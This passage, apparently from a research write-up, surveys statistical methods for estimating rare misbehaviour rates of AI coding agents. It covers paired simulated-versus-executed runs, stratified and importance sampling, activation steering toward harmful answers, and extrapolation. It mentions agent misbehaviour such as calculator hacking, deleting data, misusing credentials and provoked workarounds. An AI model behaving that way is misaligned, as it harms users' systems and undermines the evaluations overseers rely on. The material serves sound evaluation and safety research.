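| Real driving at intersections, distance to the nearest vehicle (Sim2Val) | 0.995 | 83% |
| nuPlan drives near long vehicles, distance from the recorded path (Sim2Val) | 0.79 | 51% |
| Four-legged robot, accuracy of its speed (Sim2Val) | 0.07 | None |

In the nuPlan row, the low-compute measurement is an open-loop score and the high-compute one is a closed-loop simulation. These open-loop scores ranked planners badly, but they can still make the closed-loop estimate for a single planner more precise, because they only need to indicate which scenes are hard for that planner. A coding developer could try the same with scores on logged steps, which take far less compute than simulated runs.

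Luo and colleagues also trained a small neural network to predict the closed-loop result from several open-loop scores and features of the scene. At intersections, their method reduced the variance by up to 35% with this neural network and up to 22% without it. For a coding agent, the features might include the length of the run and whether it needed network access.

The correlation between simulated and executed outcomes for whole runs of a coding agent is unknown. The nearest available figure comes from the published error rates of SWE-World's larger reward model, which imply a correlation of about 0.54 between predicted and real test verdicts, enough to save 29% of the test executions. But those predicted and real verdicts are for the same code. A simulated run and an executed run usually produce different code, and even two executed runs of the same task often end differently, so the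 correlation for whole runs is probably lower.

Badithela and colleagues reduced this kind of noise by using the same random seed in both runs and averaging 20 simulated attempts for each real one. Averaging several simulated runs per task should help with coding agents too, though it would use more tokens.

### Failures too rare for the paired sample

Suppose a developer forecasts 1.7 cases of some misbehaviour per 100,000 runs of a coding agent when the true rate is 35, an error as large as the one Williams and colleagues made about calculator hacking. Would 500 pairs reveal the developer's error?

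In 84% of such tests, the executed runs would contain no cases. The simulated ones would almost certainly contain none either, so the correction would be zero and the forecast would stay at 1.7. The calculated standard error of the correction would also be zero, wrongly suggesting that the simulator was accurate. Most of the remaining tests would contain one case, which adds 1/500, or 200 per 100,000, and makes the corrected forecast almost six times too high. These errors would average out over many tests, but the forecast from any single test would be badly wrong.

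If the developer finds no case in 500 runs, they can rule out only rates above about 600 per 100,000, at 95% confidence. They would have to execute about 29,000 runs to expect ten cases.

### Sampling the risky cases

Williams and colleagues suggest that future simulations could sample risky cases more heavily and then correct for the imbalance. The simplest version is stratified sampling, in which the developer divides the sessions into groups and samples each group at its own rate.

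Suppose 2% of sessions involve deleting data or using credentials, and these account for 30 of the 35 failures per 100,000 sessions. The developer executes 400 of these risky sessions and 100 of the others. The risky sessions fail 1.5% of the time, so about six of the 400 fail. Multiplying 1.5% by the group's 2% share of all sessions gives 30 failures per 100,000 sessions, with a standard error of about 12. If the developer had instead chosen the 500 sessions at random, most probably none would have failed, leaving no usable estimate.

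The estimate will usually miss the five cases in ordinary sessions. The 100 runs without a failure there rule out only a failure rate above about 3%, a hundred times the rate of 30 per 100,000. The developer is relying on a prior belief about where failures occur, which may be wrong for new kinds of misbehaviour. Leaving out ordinary sessions would be worse. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) concentrates on failure-prone test questions but includes ordinary ones to limit how much any single failure can count towards the estimate.

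*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) makes the model riskier instead of selecting risky tasks. The method adds a vector to the model's internal activations that makes harmful answers more likely, then samples from this altered model. Importance sampling corrects the count, so an answer that the altered model gives 100 times as often as the original counts as a hundredth of a case. The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough for probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. The paper tests single answers from small open models that don't reason first, and leaves agents to future work. Over a whole coding run, the importance weights would become as uneven as they do for logged runs. One of the paper's techniques limits this by using the altered model only for the first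 tokens of an answer. A developer could similarly use the altered model for one decision in a coding run and the original model for the rest.

In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) studied models that complete short pieces of security-sensitive code. In one test, the model must write a comparison of two secret tokens that takes the same time whatever they contain, and it fails if it writes an ordinary `==`. The researchers compared the model before and after safety training, shifted its token probabilities toward and then past those of the earlier version until failures were common, and extrapolated back to the unaltered safety-trained model's failure rate. With about 1,000 labelled samples, they could estimate rates down to about 1 in 100,000, and 37 of 41 estimates were within a factor of three of direct measurements.

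They also tried reweighting. It was more accurate than extrapolation for short expressions, which can fail in only one way, but was sometimes far off for whole functions, which can fail in several. The altered model did not always produce every kind of failure, so the estimate could leave some out. A coding agent can misbehave in many more ways than a function can be insecure, so reweighting may miss more of an agent's failures.

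In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead extrapolate from a small set of requests to a larger one. They measure how likely each test request is to produce the bad behaviour, fit a line to suitably transformed values for the ten riskiest, and extend the line to the larger number of requests. When they used 900 requests to predict the risk of the riskiest request among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten. The method estimates the risk of the worst request, which matters when a single failure would be a disaster, but it assumes that users' requests resemble the test requests.

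None of these methods can find a failure whose trigger is absent from the test. Williams and colleagues make this point about new abilities that old conversations never require. Similarly, if a simulator never returns the error message that would provoke a workaround, the test will miss that workaround however the developer samples.

### Choosing which runs to execute

A developer can also make the paired correction more efficient by executing the runs in which the simulator is most likely to be wrong. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, do this for predictions in opinion surveys, census data and protein research, measuring mainly the cases where the model is unsure. If run i has a probability πᵢ of being chosen from N simulated runs, the corrected rate is

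simulated failure rate + (1/N) × sum of (Yᵢ − fᵢ)/πᵢ over the executed runs.

Each executed run is weighted by the inverse of its chance of selection, so a run with a 1 in 200 chance counts 200 times. This weighting requires every run to have a nonzero chance of selection.

Dividing by πᵢ is necessary. Suppose one simulated run in ten departs from the log within its first few commands, and the simulator underestimates the failure rate by 10 percentage points in those runs and by 1 point in the others. The simulated failure rate should then be raised by 1.9 points. A developer who executed only the early departures and applied their average difference to all runs would raise it by 10 points.

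Early departure from the log is a reasonable signal when the simulator works from one, as OpenAI's does for Codex, because after that point the simulator can no longer copy recorded outputs. The signal takes no extra computation, but it is crude because many departures are harmless.

The developer could also use the simulator's uncertainty to choose which runs to execute. The simulator would write each tool output several times, and the developer would execute the runs in which the versions disagree on something important, such as whether a test passes. This would miss errors that the simulator repeats in every version. In EnvSimBench, models often predicted a tool's message correctly while getting the underlying data wrong, so the repeated messages might agree despite the error.

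Poor uncertainty scores can make the result worse than random selection would. Estimates can be noisy and intervals wide, because a large error in a run that seemed safe receives a large weight (*Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, 2025). The method in *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (Ma and Candès, 2026) learns from the data how much to rely on the scores. For a first test, a developer would do well to pick half of the runs at random.

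### What researchers have tried on coding agents

Nobody seems to have published a test of the paired correction on a coding agent's simulated runs, or of using early departure or simulator uncertainty to choose which runs to execute. SWE-World compares predicted verdicts with real ones but does not use the difference to correct a forecast. Similar omissions are common in neighbouring fields. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that write programs for robots, finds that reports rarely state how simulated results relate to real ones.

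Reichherzer and colleagues study rare failures in code, but their models write a single expression or function and never see a tool output. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) leaves the model unchanged and allocates more of the sampling budget to promising partial responses. This resembles forking a coding run at the moments that look dangerous, but the method also samples text rather than agent runs. *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (2026) tests agents and uses each result to choose the next scenario. It aims to find serious failures on a limited budget, and the failures it finds can't be used to estimate a failure rate unless the evaluator also corrects for how the search chose its scenarios.

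*EarlyEval* has the most relevant results on coding agents. It stops about 35% of SWE-bench Verified runs early and predicts their outcomes. This reduces input tokens by a third and shifts each agent's measured success rate by 1.1 percentage points on average. Letting a random tenth of the stopped runs finish would be enough to estimate that shift and correct for it.
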